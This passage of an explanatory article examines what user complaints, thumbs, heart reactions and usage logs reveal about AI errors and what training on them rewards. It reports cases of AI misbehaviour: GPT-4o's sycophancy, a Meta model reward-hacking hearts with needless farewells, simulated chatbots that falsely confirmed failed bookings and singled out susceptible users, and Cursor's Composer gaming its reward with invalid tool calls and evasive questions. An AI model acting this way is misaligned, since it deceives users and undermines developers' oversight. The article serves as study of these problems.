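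Silence was also partly inevitable, because in 63% of the conversations the user sent only one message. In longer conversations, users gave no sign in 50% of failures. If users caught only the failures they mentioned, their catch rate would be 21% across all conversations and 50% in the longer ones. Model B would look better at 21%, and Model A at 50%. The ranking could therefore depend on whether a developer gathers feedback from quick questions or long exchanges. However, the true catch rate for factual errors is probably lower than either figure, because a false statement is harder to notice than an answer that misses the point.

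Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, which is the best evidence that the gaps are not random. Potts and Sudhof suggest that programmers can test the output and tend to say so when it fails. The researchers worry more about subjects in which users rarely show that anything is wrong. The pattern is consistent with some answers being easier to check than others, and programmers may also have had more at stake.

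These findings all depend on labels assigned by AI. Opus 4.6 and a second model, GPT-5.4, agreed on 94% of failure labels in a sample of 10,000 conversations, but both worked from the same summary of warning signs. When each read the conversations directly, they agreed on 86%, and even where they agreed, they could have made the same mistakes.

Potts and Sudhof then had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. The failure rate fell from 42% to under 10%, which is good evidence of progress. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but that was close to automatic, since no users were there to reply to the new answers.

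### Tests built from flagged conversations

OpenAI avoids part of the bias by using complaints to choose test prompts but not to grade the answers. It collects ChatGPT conversations that users have flagged as containing factual errors, removes identifying details, and has new models answer the same prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, describes a grading model with web access that checks the new answers for factual errors. The grader can find errors that the original user would have missed, and it need not give credit for an appealing style.

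| Model and release | Compared with | Result on user-flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | GPT-5.4 | Claims 23% more likely to be correct; responses contain an error 3% less often |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Slightly fewer errors; repeats the flagged error significantly less often |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Error rate roughly 30% lower |
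| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Error rate roughly 60% lower |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Substantially fewer errors; repeats the flagged error significantly less often |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that the two figures for GPT-5.5 differ so much because the model makes more claims per response. Suppose, for illustration, that a model makes ten separate claims in a response and each has an 8% chance of being wrong. About 57% of its responses will contain an error. If a new model gets only 6% of its claims wrong but makes thirteen per response, that share falls only to 55%, even though each claim is more likely to be right. Users who check only one or two claims are also more likely to miss an error in a longer answer.

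OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the flagged conversations are "not a representative slice of all production traffic" and that error rates on this test should be much higher than in ordinary use. OpenAI chose these conversations because they are especially likely to produce errors. The warning is about how often models err, but the selection also affects which errors the test contains.

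The test leaves out conversations in which the user missed the error, didn't mind it or didn't report it. However, the same error may still enter the test if another user reports it. If the woman with the fever reported the six-gram answer, a corrected model would also give the right limit to the next person arguing about it in a pub.

An error is more likely to go unreported when few people ask the question. In the earlier hypothetical example, users reported 10% of the errors they recognised, so a low-stakes error had a 0.4% chance of being reported and a high-stakes error a 4.8% chance. If ten casual users receive the same wrong answer, there is about a 4% chance that at least one reports it. The chance is 39% for ten high-stakes users and 98% for a thousand casual users. On these assumptions, the errors most likely to be missing from the feedback are those on obscure questions that people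 ask only out of curiosity. Errors that nearly everyone believes could also be missing, however many people see them, because each person would be very unlikely to report them.

A test set built from complaints can also misstate how quickly a model is improving. In the illustrative case, high-stakes use produces 10% of errors but 57% of flagged errors. If a new model made 60% fewer errors at high stakes and the same number elsewhere, total errors would fall by 6%, while errors on the flagged questions would fall by about 34%. Some developers may want this emphasis because high-stakes errors do more harm, but the 34% figure would overstate the improvement for an average user.

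New models also have an advantage on questions that an old model got wrong. If two models are equally accurate but err on different questions, the newer one will look much better on a collection of the older one's mistakes. Part of the improvement OpenAI reported could arise this way if many of its flagged conversations came from users of the older model in the comparison. The problem is most serious for the measure of whether a model repeats the flagged error. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, the model repeated flagged errors much less often than GPT-5.5 but made only slightly fewer errors in total, as one would expect if it avoided some of the old mistakes but made new ones.

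Comparing results across test sets is somewhat reassuring. OpenAI tests models on the flagged conversations, on prompts typical of fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations, and on the high-stakes prompts mentioned earlier. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) reports a larger improvement on the high-stakes prompts than on the flagged conversations. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported results for all three sets. GPT-5.6 Luna's error rate fell by more than 60% on the high-stakes prompts and by roughly 30% on each of the other two sets. GPT-5.6 Sol's fell by roughly 60% on all three.

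The set of fact-heavy prompts does not depend on complaints, so if complaints had badly distorted the flagged set, the two sets should have given different results. Each model's result was about the same on both. Two comparisons in rounded figures are weak evidence, and an AI grader that searches the web may miss an error in either set if many web pages repeat it. Still, the results suggest that a test built from complaints can track progress on ordinary factual questions reasonably well, even though complaints are a poor guide to how common errors are.

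### Complaints as training material

Using complaints to train a model is harder, because the developer has to infer from each complaint what a good answer would be. Liu and colleagues tested whether complaints at least identify conversations useful for training. From each of two public collections, they sampled 20,000 conversations in which users had complained and 20,000 random ones. They used GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the original chats, to write new responses, then trained two small models on them. If complaints reveal a model's weaknesses, training on the conversations with complaints should have improved the small models more.

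On MT-Bench, a test of 80 short two-part questions, the conversations with complaints helped one small model slightly more than random conversations did, and the other slightly less. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, random conversations did better in all four comparisons, though by less than a point in three of them.

On WildBench, one model scored 56 after training on random WildChat conversations and 52 after training on conversations with complaints. When GPT-4o-mini was also told what users had complained about and took that into account in the new responses, the trained model scored only 32. Liu and colleagues suggest that the training may have taught the model to guess at unstated wishes, which is unhelpful when a request is already clear.

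Liu and colleagues found that users sometimes praised a chatbot for going along with a harmful request that it should have refused. They also tried a method that simply makes praised responses more likely and criticised ones less likely, which lowered one model's WildBench score from 26 to 21 or 24, depending on which collection they used.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the way researchers have measured the benefit. They asked a large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) to improve flawed responses with and without seeing a complaint. They had planted errors in one set of 2,000 responses, such as a reversed cause and effect or a swapped name, and the simulated complaints explained how to fix them. Another set used 1,000 complaints from real conversations. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then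 judged whether each revision had dealt with the problem.

| Problems resolved | Without the complaint | With the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, planted errors | 86% | 96% |
| Small model, planted errors | 43% | 78% |
| Large model, real complaints | 70% | 89% |
| Small model, real complaints | 26% | 53% |

On a smaller sample of planted errors, even telling the model only that something was wrong, which is roughly the information in a thumbs-down, raised the share of problems resolved by about 3 percentage points for the large model and 10 for the small one. Naming the problem without giving the solution helped more, and explaining the fix helped most.

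The results for planted errors are more reliable because Don-Yehiya and colleagues knew what was wrong with each response. For real complaints, the judge assessed whether the revision addressed what the user had said. A model that has read the complaint can meet that standard by doing what the user asked, even if the user was mistaken, so some of the 19-point and 27-point gains may reflect compliance. The judge also agreed only weakly with a human annotator on real complaints (0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

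An AI had also filtered the real complaints, judging that only 48% of them would apply to everyone who asked the same question. The rest included complaints like that of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it isn't vegan. A developer who trained on all the complaints would therefore teach the model many individual preferences along with the corrections.

The same paper offers an explanation for Liu and colleagues' disappointing results. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared pairs of revisions, one written with a complaint and one without. It wasn't told about the complaint, and it often preferred the revision written without one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore looked only at cases where just the revision written with the complaint had fixed the problem. For real complaints, the judge preferred that revision in 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. Revisions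 written without a complaint made more changes to style and fewer to content, and the judge seems to have favored the style changes.

In the formula's terms, the AI judge had a low catch rate and responded to u. A developer who replaced users' ratings with such a judge could therefore get the same ranking of Models A and B. OpenAI's grader is more likely to avoid this because it uses web access to look for factual errors instead of picking the better response.

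This explanation does not settle whether complaints are good training data, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised single responses and trained no models. They expect the benefit to carry over to training, but Liu and colleagues' results leave room for doubt, since a complaint can help fix the response it was about and still be poor training data for other conversations.

Complaints seem most valuable for errors that a model cannot find by itself. In a further test with planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's revisions. It chose the correct revision 88% of the time when it could fix the error unaided, but only 72% of the time when it had needed the complaint to fix it. Users can point out such errors if they notice them. In a casual answer, though, a plausible mistake may go unnoticed, because the model cannot recognise it and the user has no reason to check.

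## What do thumbs and reactions from users reward?

Users may give a wrong answer a thumbs-up because they miss the error, like an agreeable answer, or rate it before seeing the consequences. The man in the pub, for instance, could tap the button before anyone showed him a leaflet. Developers who have trained on such ratings, or studied them, have good evidence that users reward agreement and warmth, and some evidence that they rate too early. The evidence that users reward errors they have missed is weaker.

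### The flattering update to GPT-4o

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025 combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of feedback, fresher data and changes to ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The company believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency of an AI to flatter users or agree with them.

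A new signal can weaken an old one just by taking a share of the total. In an invented example, a frank answer scores 0.6 on the main signal and 0.5 on thumbs, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.8. If thumbs count for a tenth of the total, the frank answer scores higher, by 0.59 to 0.53. If they count for three tenths, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.59 to 0.57, and training pushes the model towards it.

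Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's automated tests before the launch had looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than sycophancy, which none of the company's release tests measured. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was the wrong call. After two days of monitoring, it changed ChatGPT's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

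In this case users rewarded agreeableness, which is a different problem from failing to notice errors. Someone who asks whether to resign tonight, and is told it would be a brave decision, may have understood the answer and liked it. In that case, checking a source would not have changed their rating. OpenAI described a fault of manner and judgement, and did not report that the update made more factual errors.

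It is also unclear how much the thumbs signal contributed, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. The A/B test is firmer evidence because it measured how people responded to the finished model, regardless of what had made it flattering.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out a few days before the longer account and put more emphasis on timing. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight, which would help only if people tire of flattery.

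### What people reward with a heart

Meta's experiment with "Love" reactions shows the effect of a single signal more clearly, because the versions it compared differed only in the weight they gave that signal. Han and colleagues chose these heart reactions because there were enough of them to train on, their meaning was easy to interpret, and they correlated with continued use of the product. New users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still using Meta AI in their second week. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. The researchers adjusted for how much people used the assistant on the first day, but people who already liked it may have been more likely both to leave hearts and to return.

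In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that the 28% increase amounts to about 28 more per 100,000 messages. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, and the most visible change was a more cheerful tone. Responses did not get longer, so length does not explain the increase.

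The last row of the table shows an example of reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to raise its score without doing what its developers wanted. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to have a heart. The model with the largest weight on hearts began ending conversations for no reason. When users typed gibberish, it sometimes said goodbye in reply after reply. In one comparison, a model trained on hearts answered a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting.

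Users can see that such a farewell is out of place without checking a source, so inattention doesn't explain this failure. The users who had left hearts on real goodbyes were probably sincere. But even honest, attentive ratings can teach a model the wrong thing. Here, the reward model learned that farewells attract hearts, but not that a farewell belongs at the end of a conversation.

Han and colleagues also read through examples with hearts and saw that users sometimes left them on factual answers the users perceived as correct. Yet the reward model trained on these hearts was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones, and the team concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

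Users' failure to check answers could produce this result, because if they leave hearts on true and false answers alike, the labels contain no information about truth. But the reward model was also small, with eight billion parameters, and may not have known enough to recognise a false answer even if its labels had been perfect. And if most hearts are for warmth, facts would have little influence on them however carefully people checked. In terms of the approval formula, the model had learned to predict u, an answer's appeal, but had learned very little about e, the error rate. Han and colleagues did not report the three versions' factual accuracy, so the live test doesn't show whether the extra hearts came with more errors.

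### Why Meta kept thumbs out of direct training

A second team at Meta tried thumbs and several other reactions, and decided not to optimise for them directly. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They wanted to increase engagement, meaning how many people chat with the characters and how much. They trained models to predict whether a user would continue the chat within ten minutes, leave a heart, give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or write feedback. The models predicted thumbs-up and continuation most reliably, and in a small study those two predictions ranked versions of the chatbot much as the team's main reward model did.

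The team nevertheless found four biases in these signals. Users often withheld the thumbs-up from a clarifying question and gave it to the concrete answer that followed, so the thumbs model came to prefer long answers over clarifying questions. A good reply to the woman with the fever might ask how many tablets she has already taken, but a model trained on thumbs could learn to give a figure straight away.

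Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and flattery are common. Nie and colleagues connect this tendency with the sycophancy in ChatGPT. Similarly, farewells received hearts in the other Meta study.

The remaining biases concern context. The share of positive ratings differed between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation. If 90% of ratings are positive in one activity and 60% in another, a reward model can predict ratings fairly well from the activity alone. The predictions also depended too much on whether the user had seemed satisfied earlier in the conversation, and too little on the latest reply.

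All four biases can occur even when users notice every error. The first two arise because people rate at particular moments, and the other two because a reward model can predict a rating without identifying the reason for it.

The team's reward model for user traffic rated version 12 above the previous version 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%, while a reward model for internal test conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, the number of people chatting hardly changed and the amount they chatted fell by 2.9%. Training had raised version 12's score on the reward model without making it better for users. These reward models came mainly from trained annotators' comparisons, so the failure shows the danger of optimising any imperfect score too hard, not a danger specific to thumbs. After this release, the team began treating it as a danger sign when a reward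 model favours a new version more than 65% of the time.

Thumbs still influence the characters somewhat. The team uses the predicted thumbs-up and continuation scores to help rank candidate responses, and the best ones become training examples. This is safer than making the scores a target in reinforcement learning, which gives the model many chances to exploit a quirk in them. Ranking once can only select from responses the model already produces. This protection weakens if developers repeat the ranking many times, as Han and colleagues did over about 10,000 training steps.

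### Ratings before and after people act

The studies from OpenAI and Meta do not show whether users would have changed their ratings later. The best large-scale evidence on this comes from Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, replace their moral judgements with the AI's, or lead them to hand over personal decisions. In serious cases, Claude agreed that a user was the target of a conspiracy, declared a partner "toxic", or wrote the full text of a message to an ex.

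Severe cases were rare. In 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025, the most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300. For the ratings, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. They used an AI classifier to identify interactions that carried a moderate or severe risk, and those in which the user's words suggested that the harm had occurred. They then compared the share of thumbs-up in each group with the average for all rated interactions.

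| What was at risk | Approval where there was a risk | Approval where harm seemed to have occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| The user's own value judgements | Above average | Below average |
| Actions in line with the user's values | Above average | Below average |

Approval was high in conversations that carried a risk and low in those where people seemed to have acted and regretted it, as one would expect if many users rate too early. This comparison is close to a natural test of feedback before and after consequences. For example, someone who asks for a message to an ex and receives a polished one can judge the wording but not the reply it will get. If they send it, the ex blocks them, and they return to the chat, they can then judge the message by its result.

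False beliefs are the exception, and the part of the study most relevant to unnoticed errors. People who seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in some cases to have acted on it, still rated the conversation above average. Most of them expressed continued belief rather than regret. Nothing had happened to correct their belief, so their feedback had not improved with time. The man in the pub is in a similar but milder position, because he could approve of "six grams" for years if nothing leads him to look it up.

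Users' liking for agreement also plays a part in this exception. Claude more often confirmed false claims that users already believed, and seldom invented its own. Users commonly asked for that confirmation and then built on it. They may have approved because they didn't notice the claims were false, because they liked hearing them confirmed, or both.

The comparison is weaker than a before-and-after test, mainly because the researchers identified harm partly from what users said. They counted statements such as "I regretted it instantly" as signs that an action had gone wrong, and someone who writes that is unlikely to give a thumbs-up. Sharma and colleagues explain the low ratings this way. The exception has the same problem, because grateful remarks such as "you've opened my eyes" counted as signs that a user had adopted a false belief. Some of the difference between the rows may therefore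 come from how people express regret and belief, rather than from what happened to them.

The study also identified harm only where users had mentioned it in the same conversation. Suppose 100 people each send a message that Claude wrote, and it goes well for 70 of them. If 5 of those 70 and 15 of the 30 disappointed users return to report what happened and rate the conversation, only a quarter of the ratings will be positive. Approval would seem to fall sharply once users had seen the consequences, even though most were happy with the result.

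The study also did not follow the same people over time, so those who regretted a message may have differed from the start from those who had only asked for one. Each rating covers a whole conversation, sometimes with more than a hundred exchanges, and the data do not show how the user would have rated a more cautious answer. Anthropic adds that people who rate conversations may not be typical users and probably choose notably good or bad conversations to rate. The pattern was consistent across subjects, which makes it less likely that it arises merely because people rate conversations about relationships more warmly than those about software.

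Asking the same people twice removes some of these problems. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated AI conversations immediately and again after a related event, such as the arrival of a booking confirmation. They gave 71 follow-up ratings over two weeks. Trust changed most clearly (p = 0.045), mostly downwards, and participants said they had checked other sources or reviewed their options. But the first questionnaire covered six qualities. If the researchers tested each one separately, there would be roughly a one-in-four chance of at least one result this strong even if nothing had changed. The study supports the idea that people revise their ratings, but it doesn't show how often they do.

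Two papers argue that the whole training system has this short horizon. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) points to commercial incentives as well as ratings, since usage-based pricing and customer-retention targets also reward quick, pleasant exchanges. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) adds that training a model on written principles reduces its dependence on ratings but still generally judges one output at a time. Neither paper measures how much the short horizon changes a model.

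Anthropic's preference model, which scores responses for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, did not show users' apparent preference for harmful responses. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to lead Claude to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 responses to each, and used the preference model to choose from increasingly large sets of them. If the model had favoured harmful responses, their share would have risen as the sets grew, but it changed little. Training on this model would not have made the problem much worse or solved it.

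### Simulated users and hidden failures

Before any of these results appeared, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a model might learn from thumbs if users gave misleading ratings. The researchers had language models play the users and trained small chatbots with a method that needs only good or bad labels. They also listed reasons why real people might give misleading feedback, including a taste for validation, short-sightedness and a limited view of what the chatbot has done, and their experiments roughly correspond to these reasons.

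In one experiment, users asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that the users could not see. They tended to rate the chatbot badly when it admitted the failure. In training, it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk people out of the trip by asking, for example, whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users approved of the false confirmations only because they believed them, which makes this the clearest demonstration in these studies that training can reward an error because nobody has noticed it.

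This is an extreme case, however, because the simulated users had no way to check the booking during the conversation, so their catch rate was zero whatever the stakes. A real traveller might look for the confirmation email, and would be more likely to do so for a honeymoon than for a table at a café. The experiment shows what happens when users cannot catch an error, but not whether they try less hard to catch one when little is at stake.

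In another experiment, users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and gave good ratings if they got it. The chatbot learned to encourage them because they rewarded agreement. In a third experiment, users were unsure whether to do something harmful. Those who went ahead had a good experience and then rated the chatbot's later messages more highly, so it learned to leave out the risks. This set-up represents users giving ratings before the long-term harm appears, though Williams and colleagues call it unrealistic.

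They also found that even when just 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from details of their character and to behave properly with everyone else. Suppose that encouragement wins approval from 90% of susceptible users and 10% of others, while caution wins 40% and 70%. Overall approval would be 69.4% if the chatbot cautioned everyone, 11.6% if it encouraged everyone, and 70.4% if it encouraged only the susceptible 2%. In an A/B test against the cautious model, the model that targets susceptible users would look like a small improvement.

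Two safeguards helped less than the researchers expected. Mixing in established safety data had little effect, even when it made up three-quarters of the training examples. Using another AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some cases. In the booking experiment, it stopped the chatbot from lying, but the chatbot then steered people away from booking more often, which was harder for the filter to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no difference between the manipulative models and the originals.

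Williams and colleagues chose how the users would behave, so their results show what bad feedback can do in training, not how often people give it. Evidence from real products has since supported part of the warning. GPT-4o became sycophantic after OpenAI added a thumbs signal, and Meta's model learned to use farewells to get heart reactions. The studies from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic did not test whether a deployed model had learned to single out susceptible users, and an overall approval rate would hardly reveal such targeting.

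### Separating inattention from agreement

Sorting the findings by cause leaves few that depend on users missing an error.

| Finding | Most likely cause | Part played by inattention |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the A/B test liked the flattering GPT-4o | Liking for agreement | Probably small, since users could see the flattery |
| Hearts favour a cheerful tone | Liking for warmth | None needed |
| The model trained on hearts can't tell fact from error | Unclear | Possible, but so are other explanations |
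| Thumbs reward final answers over questions | Timing | None needed |
| Claude users regret actions they took | Timing, or how the study identified regret | Small, since the outcome was still unknown |
| Claude users approve of false beliefs | Agreement and unnoticed error together | Possibly large |
| Simulated users reward false bookings | Unnoticed error | Total, but the users had no means of checking |

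Inattention and liking for agreement may be harder to separate than the table suggests, because people also have less reason to check an answer that agrees with them. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) shows in a theoretical model that this alone can make flattery advantageous, even if users don't reward agreement itself.

In their model, a company advertises how accurate its AI is at some tasks, and a user asks about a subject on which the AI may be less accurate. An honest answer combines what the user already expects with the AI's own evidence:

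answer = expectation + β × (evidence − expectation).

The more accurate the AI, the closer β is to one. If the man in the pub expects six grams and the AI's evidence points to four, an AI with a β of 0.5 should answer five, and one with a β of 0.9 should answer 4.2. More accurate AIs therefore depart further from what people expect, so if a weaker AI's goal is to look accurate, its best strategy is to exaggerate. The first AI might answer 4.5 instead of five, for instance. Cheng and Reshidi prove that this remains true if the user checks every answer equally often, and even if the user checks all of them.

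The result can reverse when people check surprising answers more often than expected ones. Every check tends to damage the weaker AI, because its answers are usually further from the truth. If it answers honestly, a check lowers the logarithm of the odds that it is as accurate as advertised by an average of

½ (r − 1 − ln r), where r = (1 − β of the weaker AI) / (1 − β of the advertised AI).

With values of 0.5 and 0.9, r is 5 and the log odds fall by about 1.2 on average, which divides the odds by roughly 3.3. The weaker AI can avoid some of these checks by staying close to what the user expects. If surprising answers make users check enough more often, the AI does best on some questions by answering, say, 5.5 instead of 5. No pattern of checking makes complete honesty the best policy.

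The theory assumes that the company decides in advance how its AI will slant answers, and that users know this policy and draw the right conclusions from it, though real users know far less. The assumption about surprise is easier to believe, since Knor and colleagues found that people who already doubted an answer were more likely to want to verify it.

Ordinary ratings could have a similar effect without any such strategy. Suppose users check 5% of the answers that agree with them and 40% of those that contradict them, and recognise 80% of the errors they check. Suppose also that 20% of the agreeing answers and 5% of the contradicting ones are wrong, and that users approve of 70% of the answers in which they have found no error. By the approval formula, the agreeing answers get 69.4% approval and the contradicting ones 68.9%. The less accurate answers get higher approval even though these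 users don't prefer agreement. If someone pointed out every error before they rated, approval would fall to 56% for the agreeing answers and 66.5% for the contradicting ones. Pointing out errors would do much less to change the rating of a user who had given GPT-4o a thumbs-up for its flattery.

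## What do usage logs show when people accept work unchecked?

Usage logs record implicit feedback from everyone who uses an AI product, such as whether they accepted a suggestion, edited it or asked the same question again. Developers can treat the work that people kept as good. This is reasonable if people checked the work before keeping it, but if nobody did, the logs record a wrong answer the same way as a right one.

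Programming is the most favourable case for usage logs, because some errors in code take almost no effort to find. Compilers, which translate code into instructions a computer can run, reject many mistakes automatically, and tests compare a program's results with the expected ones. Programmers can catch such errors even in a hobby project. Other errors pass every test. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes two mistakes by the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. In one project, it replaced a number with a named constant but never defined the constant, so the program failed when it reached that line. In another, it wrote a command that worked but could have let an attacker add other commands. A programmer who ran both programs would have noticed only the missing constant.

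### How indifference enters the log

Users who don't care about an answer usually don't rate it, but the usage log nearly always records something about their behavior that developers can count. The product's design determines whether it counts for or against the AI.

| What the AI does | What an indifferent user does | How a developer may count it |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests code that one key would insert | Keeps typing | Rejection |
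| Edits a file directly | Leaves the edit alone | Success |
| Asks permission to run a command | Approves it to get on with the work | Approval |
| Answers a question in a chat | Leaves | Nothing, or success if the user returns |

RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a modified code editor that reports an acceptance when the programmer presses the Tab key, and a rejection if the programmer edits something else or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. A programmer who stops to answer the phone is therefore recorded as rejecting the suggestion. Training uses these reports directly as rewards, without a reward model.

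Usage logs are ambiguous, but they cover far more people than ratings do. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from about 235,000 people, without asking any of them for a rating. Such logs include the casual users who never complain, but they do not show which users approved of the work and which never read it.

### What acceptance rates predict

Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues matched Copilot usage logs with survey answers from 2,047 programmers in an early study, *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022). Users accepted 27% of the suggestions they saw. On average, 64% of accepted suggestions were unchanged after 30 seconds, and 46% after ten minutes. Only about one in eight of the suggestions shown was therefore accepted and still unchanged ten minutes later.

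Ziegler and colleagues found that the rate at which programmers accepted Copilot's suggestions predicted how productive they felt better than any other measure, but the correlation was only 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation between users. The share of accepted suggestions that were still in place after ten minutes did not correlate with felt productivity. The researchers think this makes sense because a programmer can rewrite a suggestion and still find it useful as a template. They did not check whether the code was correct, and they cite another experiment in which people liked Copilot but finished their tasks no faster.

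The same logs allow a rough test of whether people accept more suggestions when less is at stake. American users accepted 21.2% of suggestions during working hours, 23% on weekday evenings and nights, and 23.5% at weekends, when more of the code is probably for personal projects. But when people coded mattered very little once Ziegler and colleagues controlled for who was coding. People who coded mostly at weekends accepted more at any time, and everyone accepted slightly less outside their usual hours. Weekend programmers may check less because their projects matter less, or they may write simpler code that Copilot predicts better.

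Individual habits also complicate the measure. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions tended to involve developers and projects with higher past acceptance rates. An A/B test can balance these differences between groups by assigning people at random. But they remain in the data when an AI developer trains a model on individual acceptances, because an acceptance from someone who accepts habitually counts as much as one from someone who reads carefully.

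Ziegler and colleagues also warned against optimising acceptance alone. If Copilot split each suggestion in half and offered the halves in turn, it would probably turn one acceptance into two without giving users any extra help.

### Training on live use

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, has gone furthest in describing how it trains on such data. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. In 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained the idea with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If users accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the average reward for showing it is

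0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

The model therefore gains by making only those suggestions that have more than a 25% chance of acceptance.

Correctness affects this reward only through *p*. Suppose programmers accept a plausible but wrong suggestion 60% of the time, and a correct but unfamiliar-looking one 20% of the time. The wrong suggestion earns 0.35 on average and the correct one loses 0.05, so training would encourage the wrong suggestion and suppress the correct one. Cursor's actual reward also depends on a suggestion's length and on possible jumps to other parts of the code.

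The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of opportunities to make a suggestion stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the improvement came from withholding suggestions that people would have rejected. Programmers benefit from fewer distractions, but the acceptance rate could have risen this much without the accepted code getting any better.

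Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, a model that edits files and runs commands by itself. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the company converts users' responses to the released version into rewards, updates the model, tests it for regressions and releases the new version, as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The model also responded 10.3% faster, which may have pleased some users. Edits can last longer either because they contain fewer errors or because their errors are harder to see.

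Composer twice learned to raise its score without helping users. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting those requests as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. The share of responses containing edits fell until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. Meta's thumbs data had the opposite bias because users withheld approval from clarifying questions. A model can therefore learn to ask too many or too few questions, depending on which signal its developer collects.

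Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed in live use than in a simulation, because real users are trying to get something done and are less forgiving. This is convincing for failures that interrupt the user's work, as both of these did, but less so for the command that worked while leaving an opening for attackers. Suppose programmers remove every edit that crashes but only 5% of those with a silent error. Preventing one crash would then raise the number of lasting edits as much as preventing twenty silent errors. Training on this measure would mostly remove the errors that programmers already catch.

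### What an approval tells a developer

AI agents can run programs and delete files, so many ask the user for permission first. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked before each action by default. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with no manual approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

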